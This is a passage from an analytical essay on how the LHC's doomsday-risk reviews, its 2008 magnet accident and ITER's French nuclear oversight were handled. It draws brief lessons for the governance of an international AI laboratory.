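If there are seven or more dimensions, the Sun would die before a black hole could do any harm. For five or six dimensions, the physicists needed evidence from a body dense enough to trap a fast, neutral black hole, and they found it in white dwarfs. These are burnt-out stars with about the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth. A black hole would consume a white dwarf roughly 19,000 times faster than it would consume the Earth.

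The argument required white dwarfs at least about as heavy as the Sun, with weak magnetic fields, because a strong field drains energy from cosmic rays before they hit the star. Giddings and Mangano listed eight suitable stars, aged from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. They also checked for a gap between the two halves of the argument. A black hole could threaten the Earth during the Sun's lifetime only if gravity were abnormally strong at distances up to about 20 nanometres. The survival of white dwarfs rules out abnormally strong gravity beyond about 1.5 nanometres, so it covers every such case by a wide margin.

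Neutron stars, which are denser still, provided extra support. Giddings and Mangano gave this evidence less weight because it depended on assumptions about the make-up of cosmic rays or about a stream of cosmic neutrinos that nobody had yet measured.

Speed also complicated the cosmic-ray argument for strangelets. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have been hitting iron in the Moon's surface for billions of years without converting the Moon into strange matter, but a fast strangelet might break apart before it slowed down enough to do damage. Ellis and colleagues therefore added evidence from RHIC, which had been running since 2000. The particles it produced matched those expected from a furnace at 1.6 trillion degrees, while a strangelet would fall apart at some tens of billions of degrees. They compared making a strangelet in these collisions to producing an ice cube in a furnace. Collisions at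 the LHC would be at least as hot and would contain a lower density of the protons and neutrons a strangelet needs, so the LHC was less likely than RHIC to make one. The group expected to test the furnace model with the LHC's first thousand heavy-ion collisions. The RHIC data were good evidence for the LHC's safety, but they did not exist when Brookhaven decided to start RHIC.

### Who wrote the review and who checked it

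Four of the safety group's five members worked in CERN's Theory Division. The published report lists the fifth, Igor Tkachev, under a Russian institute, though Johnson says an earlier version also gave him a CERN affiliation. Mangano was in effect reviewing his own work, because the group relied on the paper he had written with Giddings. CERN did not employ Giddings at the time but had already accepted him for the visiting post he held in 2009.

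The president of CERN's governing Council, which represents the member states, then asked the Scientific Policy Committee for a second opinion. The committee is a body of 20 outside scientists who advise the Council. Five of them examined the documents in detail: Peter Braun-Munzinger, Matteo Cavalli-Sforza, Gerard 't Hooft (a Nobel laureate in physics), Bryan Webber and Fabio Zwirner. The full committee unanimously endorsed the safety group's conclusions.

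Review by CERN's Scientific Policy Committee was a real improvement on the Manhattan Project, where the people who calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere answered only to the project. The committee's members were not CERN staff, and they reported to the governments that paid for the collider rather than to its managers. Their *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* also warned that the white-dwarf argument would need further work before being applied to much more powerful colliders. But the committee's usual job was to advise on CERN's research programme, and nobody was assigned to make the best case against starting the collider.

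The claims also became stronger as they moved up the organisation. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes. The safety group wrote of "no conceivable danger", and the committee called the result a "safety proof" that excluded "any possibility" of harm. In a September 2008 statement, CERN's director-general, Robert Aymar, called any suggestion of risk "pure fiction" (CERN 2008). Johnson is right that the evidence had not changed between these statements. But he goes too far in saying that Giddings and Mangano never used the Sun's survival as evidence, because they did so for charged black holes. He also presents the 2008 report as almost entirely abandoning the argument from Hawking radiation, but the safety group still expected black holes to evaporate and used the survival of stars as a second argument in case they did not.

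CERN released both papers in June 2008, after the committee had reviewed them. Physics World's *CERN hopes LHC report will dispel doomsday fears* (2008) reported that CERN then hoped to inject the first beams in August. Outsiders had about eleven weeks to find a mistake before the first beam. The safety group's report appeared in a peer-reviewed journal on 5 September, just before the beam.

Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist working for the German government, posted a critique of Giddings and Mangano's argument in August. He used a different model of black holes, in which one might release energy like a major nuclear explosion. He also argued that black holes smaller than Giddings and Mangano had assumed might pass through white dwarfs. He asked CERN only to raise the collider's energy gradually, not to abandon the project. Giddings and Mangano replied within 19 days that his use of the model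 was inconsistent. Two physicists who had developed the model later argued, in a paper with a colleague, that there was no danger. Johnson found no reply to the point about smaller black holes. Publication let a critic test the argument, as it should, but CERN did not have to settle his objections before going ahead.

There is also evidence that the physicists regarded the matter as closed from the start. John Ellis, a member of the safety group, told CERN colleagues in August 2008 that the best way to end the argument was to get the collider working, and that within weeks they would know the group had been right. As Johnson points out, a safe start could not show this, because the black holes might take thousands of years to grow. (A magnet accident also delayed the first collisions by more than a year.) According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Ellis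 said in 2010 that the safety reviews had had no scientific motivation and were a "foregone conclusion". He may simply have been confident in the physics, but he was also defending a project that had cost billions of dollars, and physicists remembered that the US Congress had cancelled an even larger collider in 1993.

### The lawsuit in Hawaii

In 2008, Wagner, who had written to *Scientific American*, and Luis Sancho sued the US Department of Energy in a federal court in Hawaii. They could not easily sue CERN, and the department was helping to pay for the LHC. They argued that American environmental law required the government to study the collider's effects first. Judge Helen Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but she dismissed the case because the American contribution was too small a part of the project for that law to apply.

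Opponents also failed in Europe. A Swiss court dismissed a case because CERN has immunity from legal process in Switzerland, one of its host states. The European Court of Human Rights refused to order a halt, in a short email that gave no reasons. An attempt to make the German government use its vote at CERN had also failed by early 2009, though an appeal was pending. The plaintiffs' scientific case was weak and judges might well have rejected it, but no court ever heard the evidence. Only CERN's management and the member governments could therefore have stopped the collider on safety grounds. An internationally owned AI laboratory with the same immunities would be just as hard to challenge in court.

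### Kent's criticism of the Brookhaven bounds

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, had already asked how small the risk of destroying the Earth needs to be. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) examined the figures that the two groups of physicists had offered for RHIC. The CERN theorists had used the survival of stars to show that the chance of a strangelet disaster over RHIC's ten-year run was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million. Multiplied by the world's population at the time, about six billion, that limit allows up to 120 expected deaths. Kent thought nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

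The most cautious bound in the Brookhaven report was consistent with 60,000 expected deaths. In the first version of the report, the physicists said that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the phrase after Kent objected, and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never asked the government for new approval based on the revised report. The CERN group made a similar mistake when it wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, because over that period the group's own bound on the probability of disaster would add up to one.

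Kent compared these figures with British rules for radioactive waste, which aimed to keep the risk of killing a handful of people below one in a million a year. Applying the same standard to the human population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and counting future generations would make it far stricter. He wanted society to agree on limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and wanted experts with no stake in the result to take part.

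Alvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN group, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population, which was a poor answer because people who assess risks routinely do that. The physicists' better answer, which Kent acknowledged, was that their figures were upper limits rather than estimates. The survival of the stars shows that the risk is no higher than a certain value, and if current theory is correct, the true risk is zero. The Brookhaven group considered the theory convincing enough without the astronomical evidence. That defence is reasonable, but it depends on how sure anyone can be of the theory rather than on how often disasters happen.

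### The chance that the argument is wrong

Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute made this question precise. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that a safety report gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its reasoning is sound. The probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where X is the disaster and A is the statement that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, which is the figure in the report. P(A) is the chance that the argument is sound, and P(not A) is the chance that it contains a serious flaw. P(X|not A) is the chance of disaster if it does.

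Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that even then disaster is unlikely, again one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The real risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report's argument is mistaken. A report that calls a disaster impossible sets P(X|A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound, to zero. This doesn't change the remaining risk, which is the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the probability of disaster if it is.

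To support their figure of one in a thousand, Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every journal faced the scrutiny that leading journals do. They also pointed to the Castle Bravo bomb test, whose designers had misjudged one of the bomb's reactions. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that RHIC was safe. People could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year, but by then RHIC had been running for five years on the basis of the uncorrected argument.

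For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths out of a population of 6.5 billion. The chance that the safety report's argument was flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it was, would then have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a flaw was only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no good argument for such a low figure and concluded that the report should not be the final assessment of the LHC's safety.

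Ord and colleagues were right about the formula, but probably too pessimistic about P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is wrong. A flaw in the white-dwarf calculation would matter only if extra dimensions existed in just the right form, black holes failed to evaporate, and they lost their charge anyway. If each of these had a one in 100 chance, P(X|not A) would be one in a million, far below 0.15 per cent. Most physicists would put the chances lower still. The conditions are not independent, but the dependence lowers the risk. If quantum theory were wrong enough to stop black holes evaporating, they would probably keep their charge too, and then the Earth and the Sun would have stopped them. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for building up separate layers of argument like this.

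The physicists' conclusion was therefore very probably correct, and much better supported than it had been in 2003. Their critics still had the stronger argument about procedure. Even with the generous figures above, a one in a thousand chance of a flaw would leave 6.5 expected deaths, and an unknown error in physics might affect several layers at once. Ord and colleagues recommended independent recalculation and a red team, the same remedies Ord later suggested for the Manhattan Project. Either would have cost very little compared with the collider.

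### Why an AI laboratory would find this harder

CERN's physicists could use cosmic rays as a natural experiment, because they had produced vast numbers of collisions more energetic than the LHC's long before anyone built a collider. There is no such record for AI systems more capable than today's. Developers can study earlier models, much as Ellis and colleagues used results from RHIC. But the physicists had good reason to think that collisions become less likely to produce strangelets as their energy rises, and nobody has a comparable reason to think that misalignment becomes less likely or less harmful as systems become more capable.

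The physicists also had a settled theory. They could name the objects that might be dangerous, calculate how each would move through rock or a star, and use worst-case values for uncertain quantities. There is no comparable theory of misalignment, which affects both of the probabilities that Ord and colleagues worried about. An argument that an AI system is safe is more likely to contain a serious flaw than one based on well-tested physics, and if it does, harm would not require a series of improbable physical conditions.

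## CERN's safety rules and the magnet accident of 2008

The Large Hadron Collider also posed ordinary hazards to the people who worked on it. Its beams make nearby equipment radioactive, and its magnets carry thousands of amps and need liquid helium to stay cold. National inspectors would enforce safety law at a company's plant, but they cannot simply do so at CERN. Its status as an intergovernmental organisation, which had kept the black hole dispute out of the Swiss courts, also puts it outside French and Swiss safety law.

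### Regulation by agreement

A year before the accident, Roy (2007), a CERN safety officer, described how France had reviewed the collider under a convention signed in 2000. CERN wrote an 832-page safety report, and the French nuclear regulator, ASN, had a technical institute examine it over two years. The two sides agreed on all major points, and the institute made no formal recommendations, which Roy called a first. He regarded CERN and France as equal partners rather than an operator and its regulator, though he admitted that the convention's wording suggested otherwise. He also warned that an international organisation should never waive its rights, for example by accepting a national licensing scheme.

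CERN had separate agreements with France and Switzerland, so different rules applied to different parts of the same machine. The three parties replaced these with a single agreement, which they signed on 15 November 2010 and which took effect on 16 September 2011, according to the official Swiss text, *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française* (2010).

Under the draft that CERN (2010) put to its governing Council, CERN writes its own rules on radiation and safety. The French and Swiss authorities then certify in writing that these rules protect people as well as their national regulations would. In doing so, they must consider CERN's operating requirements and "the protection of its interests". They meet CERN at least twice a year and visit the site on dates and themes that all three parties have agreed, with extra visits if needed. CERN must declare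 any significant event immediately. It must also respond to the authorities' observations and requests, but the draft does not require it to comply. Disputes that the parties cannot settle amicably go to the president of CERN's Council, who can try to conciliate, and finally to a single arbitrator.

The authorities' power to stop work is weaker. CERN must send them a safety file before starting up a new facility, but no clause expressly requires it to wait for their certificate, so this is not a hold point. France and Switzerland retain an older right to protect their own security, which includes "requesting CERN to suspend the operation of its Facilities". Any party can leave the agreement with three years' notice. ITER, by contrast, must obey French nuclear safety law.

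Evidence of how the agreement has worked is thin and comes mostly from the parties. ASN's *Protection against ionising radiation and the safety of CERN's facilities* (2011) welcomed it for allowing both regulators to carry out their monitoring fully. *Mise en œuvre, au CERN, de la directive européenne sur la radioprotection* (2016), by CERN radiation specialists Forkel-Wirth, Algoet and colleagues, describes writing their own rules as a "privilege", within limits set by European directives and host-state regulations. Their records show that in 2014 only one of 9,580 monitored workers received more than CERN's target of 3 millisieverts a year, when the limit was 20. But only two workers had exceeded 3 millisieverts in 2009, before the agreement existed. The figures suggest that CERN controls radiation well, but they do not show that the agreement is the reason.

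### The accident of 19 September 2008

Protons first circulated in the LHC on 10 September 2008. Nine days later, engineers were raising the current in one of the ring's eight sectors, in the last test before clearing the whole machine to run at 5 TeV per beam, below its planned full energy of 7 TeV.

The magnets are superconducting, which means that at 1.9 degrees above absolute zero their cables carry current with no resistance. The sector's 154 main magnets were connected in series, and technicians had soldered the cables together between one magnet and the next. Rossi (2010), the physicist who oversaw production of the magnets, puts the resistance of a typical joint at about 0.2 nano-ohms (billionths of an ohm) and that of the joint that failed at about 220. Current heats a joint according to the formula

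heat = current² × resistance

At 7,000 amps, the faulty joint gave off about 11 watts of heat, compared with about a hundredth of a watt for a typical joint. The helium could remove that heat, but not the heat produced at about 8,700 amps. As the joint warmed, its resistance rose, which made it warm faster. The copper around the cable should have taken over the current. CERN's engineers reproduced the failure in a computer model by assuming that the copper had a gap at this joint and made poor contact with the cable.

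Within a second, an electric arc punctured the helium enclosure. Helium poured into the vacuum space that insulates the magnets, at up to 20 kilograms a second, and the relief valves could not let it out fast enough. Pressure reached about 8 bar in a space designed for 1.5. The pressure tore three magnet assemblies from their anchors in the tunnel floor and moved them by up to half a metre, dragging neighbouring assemblies with them. Six tonnes of helium escaped. Nobody was hurt, but CERN had to remove 53 magnets and clean insulation fragments out of almost 3 kilometres of beam pipe. The collider did not restart until November 2009, fourteen months after the accident.

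### The joint, the detectors and the relief valves

Philippe Lebrun led the task force that investigated the damage. In March 2009 he presented a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back through its causes. In *The Sector 3-4 incident at the LHC*, Lebrun (2009) distinguished three faults: the missing solder that started the accident, the lack of sensitive detection that let it develop, and the undersized relief valves that let it spread. He listed a separate remedy for each.

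The missing solder is an inference, because the arc destroyed the joint. CERN's *Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (2008) reported that staff had made similar defects in the laboratory, but only by departing far from the proper procedure. Rossi writes that such a joint could have got through because the ultrasound equipment CERN had planned to use for inspections was not fully working until the job was almost finished. CERN thoroughly inspected only the last sector, where it found one bad joint. Earlier, delays to the helium supply line had taken up staff and attention that the joints needed.

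Rossi also blamed the design. *Difetti di progetto hanno causato l'incidente all'LHC?* (Cappellini, 2010) reprints a Nature news story in which Rossi criticised the use of the same solder for the cable joint and for the copper around it, because the second soldering could melt the first. Lyn Evans, who had led the LHC project, replied that CERN had considered a solder with a lower melting point but rejected it because it contained lead, which is hazardous to workers. Protecting workers from lead may therefore have made an accident more likely. Jim Strait of Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, thought Rossi was fundamentally right and said that such "stupid little corners" of a design get neglected "because they are boring".

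The detectors had almost no chance of catching the fault, because the bad joint produced about 2 thousandths of a volt and the system was set to react at 1 volt. Rossi writes that thermometers on the magnets had recorded a rise of 0.04 degrees, a clear sign of abnormal heating, during a test at 7,000 amps the day before the accident. Staff noticed the rise only when they reviewed the data afterward. The rise was a precursor event, but a much fainter one than the control-rod effect that Soviet physicists measured and reported in 1983.

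CERN did knowingly postpone fixing some other problems. During testing in 2008, engineers found several faults that they had no time to fix before the first beam, including a serious lack of support for some of the conductors. These faults did not cause the accident, and CERN limited the current to allow for one of them. But postponing the repairs shows that CERN was already setting its repair priorities by the start date.

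Most of the damage occurred because the relief valves were too small. Their designers had sized them for a worst case of 2 kilograms of helium a second, a tenth of the actual peak. Rossi thought that without the damage from the escaping helium, the accident would have wrecked only two magnets and dirtied part of the beam pipe. After the accident, CERN raised the worst case to 40 kilograms a second, because the arc had broken only two of the four helium lines. The French review had not corrected the original figure, although the safety report had a chapter on worst-case scenarios. Roy lists the review's subjects as access, radiation protection and the environment, so the examiners may never have looked at the valves.

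### The danger to people in the tunnel

CERN (2008) published its first analysis on 16 October, stating that "Proper safety procedures were in force" and that nobody had been put at risk. CERN's *LHC to restart in 2009* (2008) repeated this in December. A month later, the director-general set up a separate task force to investigate the danger to staff.

The task force's first results, which Trant presented in March in *First Outcome of the Task Force on Safety of Personnel* (2009), were much less reassuring. Helium displaces air, and about 640 metres of tunnel became what Trant called a "death area", where lack of oxygen would certainly have killed anyone present and cold most probably would have too. Near the damage, the helium cloud moved at about 5 metres a second, while people evacuate at about 1.2. More than six hours later, air leaving the tunnel still contained only 11 per cent oxygen,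 about half the normal amount. The pressure also forced open a ventilation door at one end of the sector. Trant noted that the danger stayed within the sector and its access areas partly because the arc happened near the middle, and that a similar arc could occur anywhere in the cold machine.

CERN's statement was probably true of the day itself, since the inquiry reported no injuries, but it was premature as a judgement on the procedures. Roy (2009), in *Consequences for safety of personnel following S34*, acknowledged that some of the access restrictions CERN imposed after the accident "went much beyond the previously agreed rules". The task force wanted to keep people out of both the sector under test and its neighbours, and to have barriers that would stop helium from reaching the caverns where physicists work on the detectors. CERN would not have needed these measures if the old procedures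 had been good enough.

The task force's final report, *Task Force Report, Safety of Personnel in LHC underground areas* (Delille, Evrard and colleagues, 2009), went to an external committee of five safety experts. The committee published its own assessment, *Report of the External Advisory Committee* (Hoppe, Manzlak and colleagues, 2009), in June 2009.

CERN acted on the main recommendations before restarting. It sealed off the caverns, modified the ventilation doors, and divided its electrical tests into two phases, with strict limits on access above 1,000 amps. Coupard, Foraz and Grillot report in *First LHC Shutdown* that under these limits, testing one sector could close half the ring, so staff ran tests overnight and the schedule slipped.

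Other measures took longer. Trant (2010), in *Safety Taskforce follow-up in perspective with 2nd LHC physics run in 2011*, said that many of the solutions were valid only for the first run. Practical training with emergency breathing apparatus began in late summer 2009. CERN's *Biocell Training course mandatory for accessing the LHC tunnel* (2010) reported that about 1,350 of the roughly 1,700 people with access had taken the training, which CERN made compulsory from December 2010, more than two years after the accident.

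### Restarting at half energy

CERN also asked outsiders to judge whether the repaired machine would be safe to switch on. Eight of the nine members of its risk panel came from other laboratories and universities, including Fermilab. They had access to the task force's preliminary report and spoke to the people doing the repairs.

CERN's *Risk Panel Report* (2009) called the repair schedule "very aggressive" and recommended putting quality first. The panel agreed with the official explanation that a bad joint was the most likely cause, but it did not rule out other causes, because attempts to reproduce such a joint with standard parts had never produced a resistance above 10 nano-ohms. It judged running at 5 TeV per beam an acceptable risk for up to a year, provided that CERN finished the new detection system and improved the relief valves.

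The panel was independent of CERN's management but shared its ambitions. It wanted the collider running as soon as possible, for the sake of "the rich physics that we all believe is waiting for us". It defined an unacceptable risk as anything that could stop the LHC for more than half a year, a standard for protecting a machine. It had urged CERN to consider fitting large relief valves around the whole ring if the schedule slipped. CERN restarted the collider with these valves on only half the ring, because fitting them on the other half would have meant warming up the magnets there. It put smaller devices on that half instead.

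Engineers then discovered that even where the cable joint was good, the copper around it might also have a gap, and a puff of warm helium from a nearby magnet could then be enough to melt the cable. The new detectors could not find such gaps in advance. Staff could measure them accurately only in warm sectors, and in the three sectors that had stayed cold they could not rule out gaps of up to 70 millimetres.

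In August 2009 CERN cut the starting energy to 3.5 TeV per beam. The energy stored in a magnet rises with the square of its field, so running at half the design energy reduced the energy an accident could release to about a quarter. CERN's *LHC to run at 3.5 TeV for early part of 2009-2010 run* (2009) quoted the director-general, Rolf Heuer, as saying that this would give operators experience of running the machine safely while still allowing new discoveries. Symmetry's *LHC to start at 3.5 TeV in November* (2009) reported a plan to move towards 5 TeV during 2010. CERN instead kept the collider at 3.5 TeV, and CERN Courier's *The subtle side of superconductivity* (2010), an article based on Rossi's paper, said that it would stay there through 2011.

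This sacrificed performance for safety, but it was also a compromise. The complete repair meant strengthening about 10,000 joints. Johnston (2010), in *'Subtle defect' worry at LHC*, expected this work to take a year, starting in 2012. Rossi wrote that CERN would find time for the repair only once the machine had produced enough data "to satisfy the high energy physicists".

### Why CERN could afford to be open

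CERN published its first analysis within a month of the accident, a fuller one in December 2008 and the task force's final report at the end of March 2009. Rossi then criticised the design, the inspections and the risk analysis in a scientific journal while the collider was still running with a known defect. Soviet operators had also run reactors with a fault that affected every reactor of that design, but nobody had properly explained it to them.

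The LHC's low hazard explains much of the difference. A helium leak could kill people in the tunnel, but it could not force a city to evacuate, and no country's electricity depended on the collider. Running it at half energy delayed some physics research. CERN had no military secrets to protect, and the 20 governments that paid for the machine would have learned about a fourteen-month shutdown anyway. But CERN did have a reason to play the accident down, because it had just spent months assuring the public that the collider was safe.

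The absence of a rival explains less of CERN's openness, because CERN had one. The Register's *Magnet supports give way at LHC* (2007) called Fermilab CERN's "chief rival" when reporting that supports had failed during a test of magnets Fermilab built for the LHC. But the two laboratories also depended on each other. Fermilab staff sat on CERN's risk panel, and Fermilab's director publicly praised the repairs in 2009. Rivalry need not prevent openness when competitors share the work and the results. An internationally owned AI laboratory set up to beat another country would have no such relationship with its rival, and would have more to lose by publishing its faults.

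## ITER, an international organisation under a French regulator

CERN writes its own safety rules and asks its host states to certify them. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Cadarache in southern France, also belongs to an intergovernmental organisation, but it is subject to French nuclear safety law. The French regulator can inspect the site, demand documents and forbid the next stage of construction. In January 2022 it refused to let ITER start joining the reactor's main parts.

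ITER is a tokamak, a machine that uses magnets to hold very hot gas inside a doughnut-shaped steel chamber called the vacuum vessel. It will heat heavy forms of hydrogen to 150 million degrees so that their nuclei fuse, and it is designed to produce 500 megawatts for 400 seconds. Fusion involves no chain reaction that could run away as Chernobyl's did, but tritium, one of the fuels, is radioactive, and the neutrons from fusion will make the machine radioactive too. The vacuum vessel is the first barrier that keeps this radioactive material in, so a badly made vessel is a safety problem as well as a scientific one.

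### Who answers for a part

ITER has seven members: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The EU pays almost half the cost of construction and the others share the rest equally. According to Sirinelli (2021), about 90 per cent of the contributions are in kind, meaning members send components instead of money. Each member has a "domestic agency" that places contracts with manufacturers. According to Science (2014), every member wanted experience of building a reactor in case fusion became a lucrative industry, so the treaty divided the components among them. Six countries made the superconducting cable for the magnets.

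The central body, the ITER Organization, oversees the design and assembles the parts. It is also the nuclear operator under French law, so it answers for the safety of the whole reactor, including parts it did not buy. The vacuum vessel, for example, consists of nine wedge-shaped sectors of 440 tonnes each, four from South Korea and five from Europe. According to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026), two companies in Italy made the pieces of the European sectors for Fusion for Energy, the EU's domestic agency, which delivered the finished sectors to Cadarache. If a weld is bad, the manufacturer answers to the agency that holds its contract, but the ITER Organization has to explain the weld to the regulator.

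French rules do not exempt the operator when a fault starts with a supplier. If a part does not meet its requirements (a "deviation" under the rules), the operator must ensure that someone identifies the technical, organisational and human causes, chooses a remedy, carries it out and checks that it worked.

These rules apply to ITER because of its founding treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006). Article 14 requires the organisation to "observe applicable laws and regulations of the Host state" on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing and several other matters. France is not a party to the treaty, because the EU's nuclear body, Euratom, signed for Europe. A separate agreement between France and the ITER Organization, in force since 2008, made the site inviolable and gave the organisation immunity from French courts,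 but allowed for further protocols on inspections.

It is therefore unclear how France could punish ITER for ignoring an order. In practice, the regulator has more power over ITER than a court would, because ITER needs the regulator's consent for each major stage of the work. An internationally owned AI laboratory could copy Article 14 in a single sentence, but the clause would be only as effective as the host state's AI law and the regulator that enforced it.

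### The management assessment of 2013

The treaty requires an assessment of ITER's management every two years. William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, led the third, in 2013. His team made 11 main recommendations. Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014) reported that these included instilling a nuclear safety culture, drawing up a realistic schedule and simplifying the bureaucracy.

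Much of the assessment concerned the division of power. Domestic agencies in conflict with the central managers sometimes went to the ITER Council, the members' governing body, without the managers' knowledge. The Council acted only on unanimous decisions, and politics often influenced its votes. The nationalities of senior staff had to reflect each member's share of the funding. This division of power can affect safety indirectly, because a manager will find it harder to make an agency stop production and fix a part if the agency can overrule the manager through the Council.

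The Council accepted the assessment in February 2014 but let only a few senior managers and Council members read it. The Council's chairman, Robert Iotti, told Science that the Council had feared people who did not know the ITER treaty would see the project as "a major failure". The United States had threatened more than once to stop paying, so bad publicity was a real danger to ITER. But the restriction kept the recommendation on safety culture from most of the staff whose habits it was supposed to change.

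Within three weeks, someone leaked the executive summary to the New Yorker despite the restriction. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) quoted the summary's warning that the project "could drift out of control". An Indian team had raised many of the same problems in 2011. Iotti said that this time the Council would act on them.

Bernard Bigot, who became ITER's director-general in 2015, wrote that year in *Pull together for fusion* that it was too late and too costly to reverse some decisions, such as how to fabricate the vacuum vessel. ITER would have to solve the resulting problems "downstream", and he set up a joint team with the domestic agencies to anticipate them.

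In January 2016 Bigot met the commissioners of ASN, the French nuclear regulator, which had also examined CERN's collider. According to the ITER Organization's own account, *Regulator notes efforts on safety culture* (2016), the commissioners acknowledged ITER's efforts since mid-2014 to establish a safety culture and monitor contractors better, and said they would keep watching both subjects. They were praising ITER's efforts more than its results.

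### Dropped parts and forged certificates

ASN inspected the site on 2 July 2021 and reported its findings to the director-general in a letter, *Contrôle des installations nucléaires de base* (2021). Factory workers had dropped parts of vacuum vessel sectors in South Korea in April and in Italy in May. After an alert from ASN, ITER had discovered that someone had forged welders' qualification certificates. A contractor had also recorded a weld as sound when an X-ray had shown a defect. ITER caught that mistake, but the contractor explained it only as a copying error, and ASN asked for a fuller explanation.

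Suppliers were to blame for several of these faults, but the ITER Organization was slow to hand over documents. The inspectors asked to see requests for design changes that affected radiation protection. After reminders, ITER sent only extracts, and it did not send the full documents until 20 July, the date of ASN's letter. ASN quoted Article 14 to ITER and told it that these difficulties in obtaining documents breached the regulations.

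Inspectors returned unannounced in October. They found that the first two sectors, both from South Korea, did not match their specified dimensions, and asked whether ITER's planned welding methods would still work. They also asked how ITER prevented fraud. According to ASN's October 2021 letter, ITER's specifications had proposed anti-counterfeiting seals for the X-rays of welds, but ITER had not adopted them, and contractors used various other systems. In its annual report for 2021, ASN called the construction site relatively satisfactory overall, but noted that it had not received reports of the faults in the vessel's welds and weld inspections.

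Michel Claessens, a former head of communications at ITER, made a more serious accusation. He alleged that the organisation silenced or dismissed employees who spoke openly about problems with the reactor (Claessens, 2021). He relied partly on conversations with staff, including several heads of department. ASN's inspection letters from 2021 do not cover the treatment of employees, so they neither confirm nor refute his allegation.

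### The hold point

France authorised the construction of ITER in 2012, after the regulator, ASN, had reviewed the design. In 2013 ASN set hold points at several key stages of construction, none of which may begin until ASN has accepted the safety case for it. Gilles Perrier, the head of ITER's safety and quality department, explained in *The next step in ITER licensing* (2022) that a regulator that has approved a design still needs to know that what the builders have made matches it.

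The third hold point covers tokamak assembly. Perrier explained that ITER could not weld the first two vessel sectors together, a step it regarded as irreversible, until ASN agreed. ITER could still fit out the sectors and lower them into the pit.

ITER applied to ASN on 1 February 2021, and ASN had a year to examine the file. On 25 January 2022 its president, Bernard Doroszczuk, replied in *Demande d'engagement de l'assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l'intérieur du cryostat* (2022) that assembly could not begin. He gave seven reasons:

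- ITER expected the machine to produce more neutrons over its life than the design limit allowed.
- Its maps of radiation levels did not properly account for materials becoming more radioactive with use.
- It had not finished designing the radiation shielding.
- It was unsure how much of certain radioactive products an accident could set loose.
- Its model of the building left out recent changes in weight and known faults, such as places where the base slab had lifted off its earthquake bearings.
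- The same model left out some extreme loads, including a very severe earthquake and a combination of heat with the pressure from a total release of helium.
- The first two vessel sectors had the wrong dimensions, so the planned methods of welding and inspecting them might not work.

Several of these problems make each other worse. More neutrons may require more shielding, which adds weight to the slab. ASN had let ITER pour the slab's concrete in 2014, but had asked it to prove, before installing any equipment, that the slab could bear the load. Doroszczuk wrote that ITER might find it hard to protect workers from radiation without overloading the building. He advised a thorough design review, preferably with outside help, before ITER applied again. He also urged ITER to avoid hard-to-reverse work on the misshapen sectors.

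ITER described the letter more gently. Perrier wrote that ASN had requested "some further clarifications" on the slab, the radiation maps and the welding. He did not mention the excess neutrons, the unfinished shielding or the design review. The World Nuclear News article *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator* reported that ITER hoped to provide all the answers by the end of April and saw no effect on its schedule.

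### What ASN meant by a lack of safety culture

Inspectors returned on 1 February 2022 to ask what ITER had done about the misshapen sectors, which it had known about since May 2020. In *Contrôle des installations nucléaires de base* (2022), ASN wrote that ITER had started to analyse the causes late and had still not approved any measures to prevent the same fault in the sectors that the South Korean and European agencies were making. As with the Leningrad reactor accident of 1975, the people who most needed the lesson had not received it, though at ITER this was because of slow work rather than secrecy.

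The inspectors found a similar delay with the reactor's fuel pipes. A contractor was welding them by hand, although ITER's requirements called for automatic welding, and ITER had approved the contractor's welding plan in advance. According to its records, ITER discovered the mistake on 8 July 2021 but did not open a deviation report until 25 November. The welding continued before anyone had shown that hand welding was acceptable.

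ASN concluded that this amounted to a "défaut de culture de sûreté", a lack of safety culture, and quoted the IAEA's definition of the term. No accident had happened. ASN based its judgement on dated records of how long ITER took to deal with known faults, so its diagnosis avoided the circularity of those that investigators make after an accident. ASN repeated the criticism in its annual report for 2022 and asked ITER to provide information "transparently, promptly and fully".

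At the end of 2022 ITER announced a further delay. Besides the problems with the sectors' dimensions, it had found corrosion damage in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields, which fit around the vessel. The shields carry about 23 kilometres of welded piping, according to Nuclear News' *Stress corrosion cracking and welding nonconformities are behind ITER's fresh delays* (2022). Three sectors needed repairs, including one that ITER had lowered into the pit in May, four months after ASN's refusal. The repairs continued into 2025.

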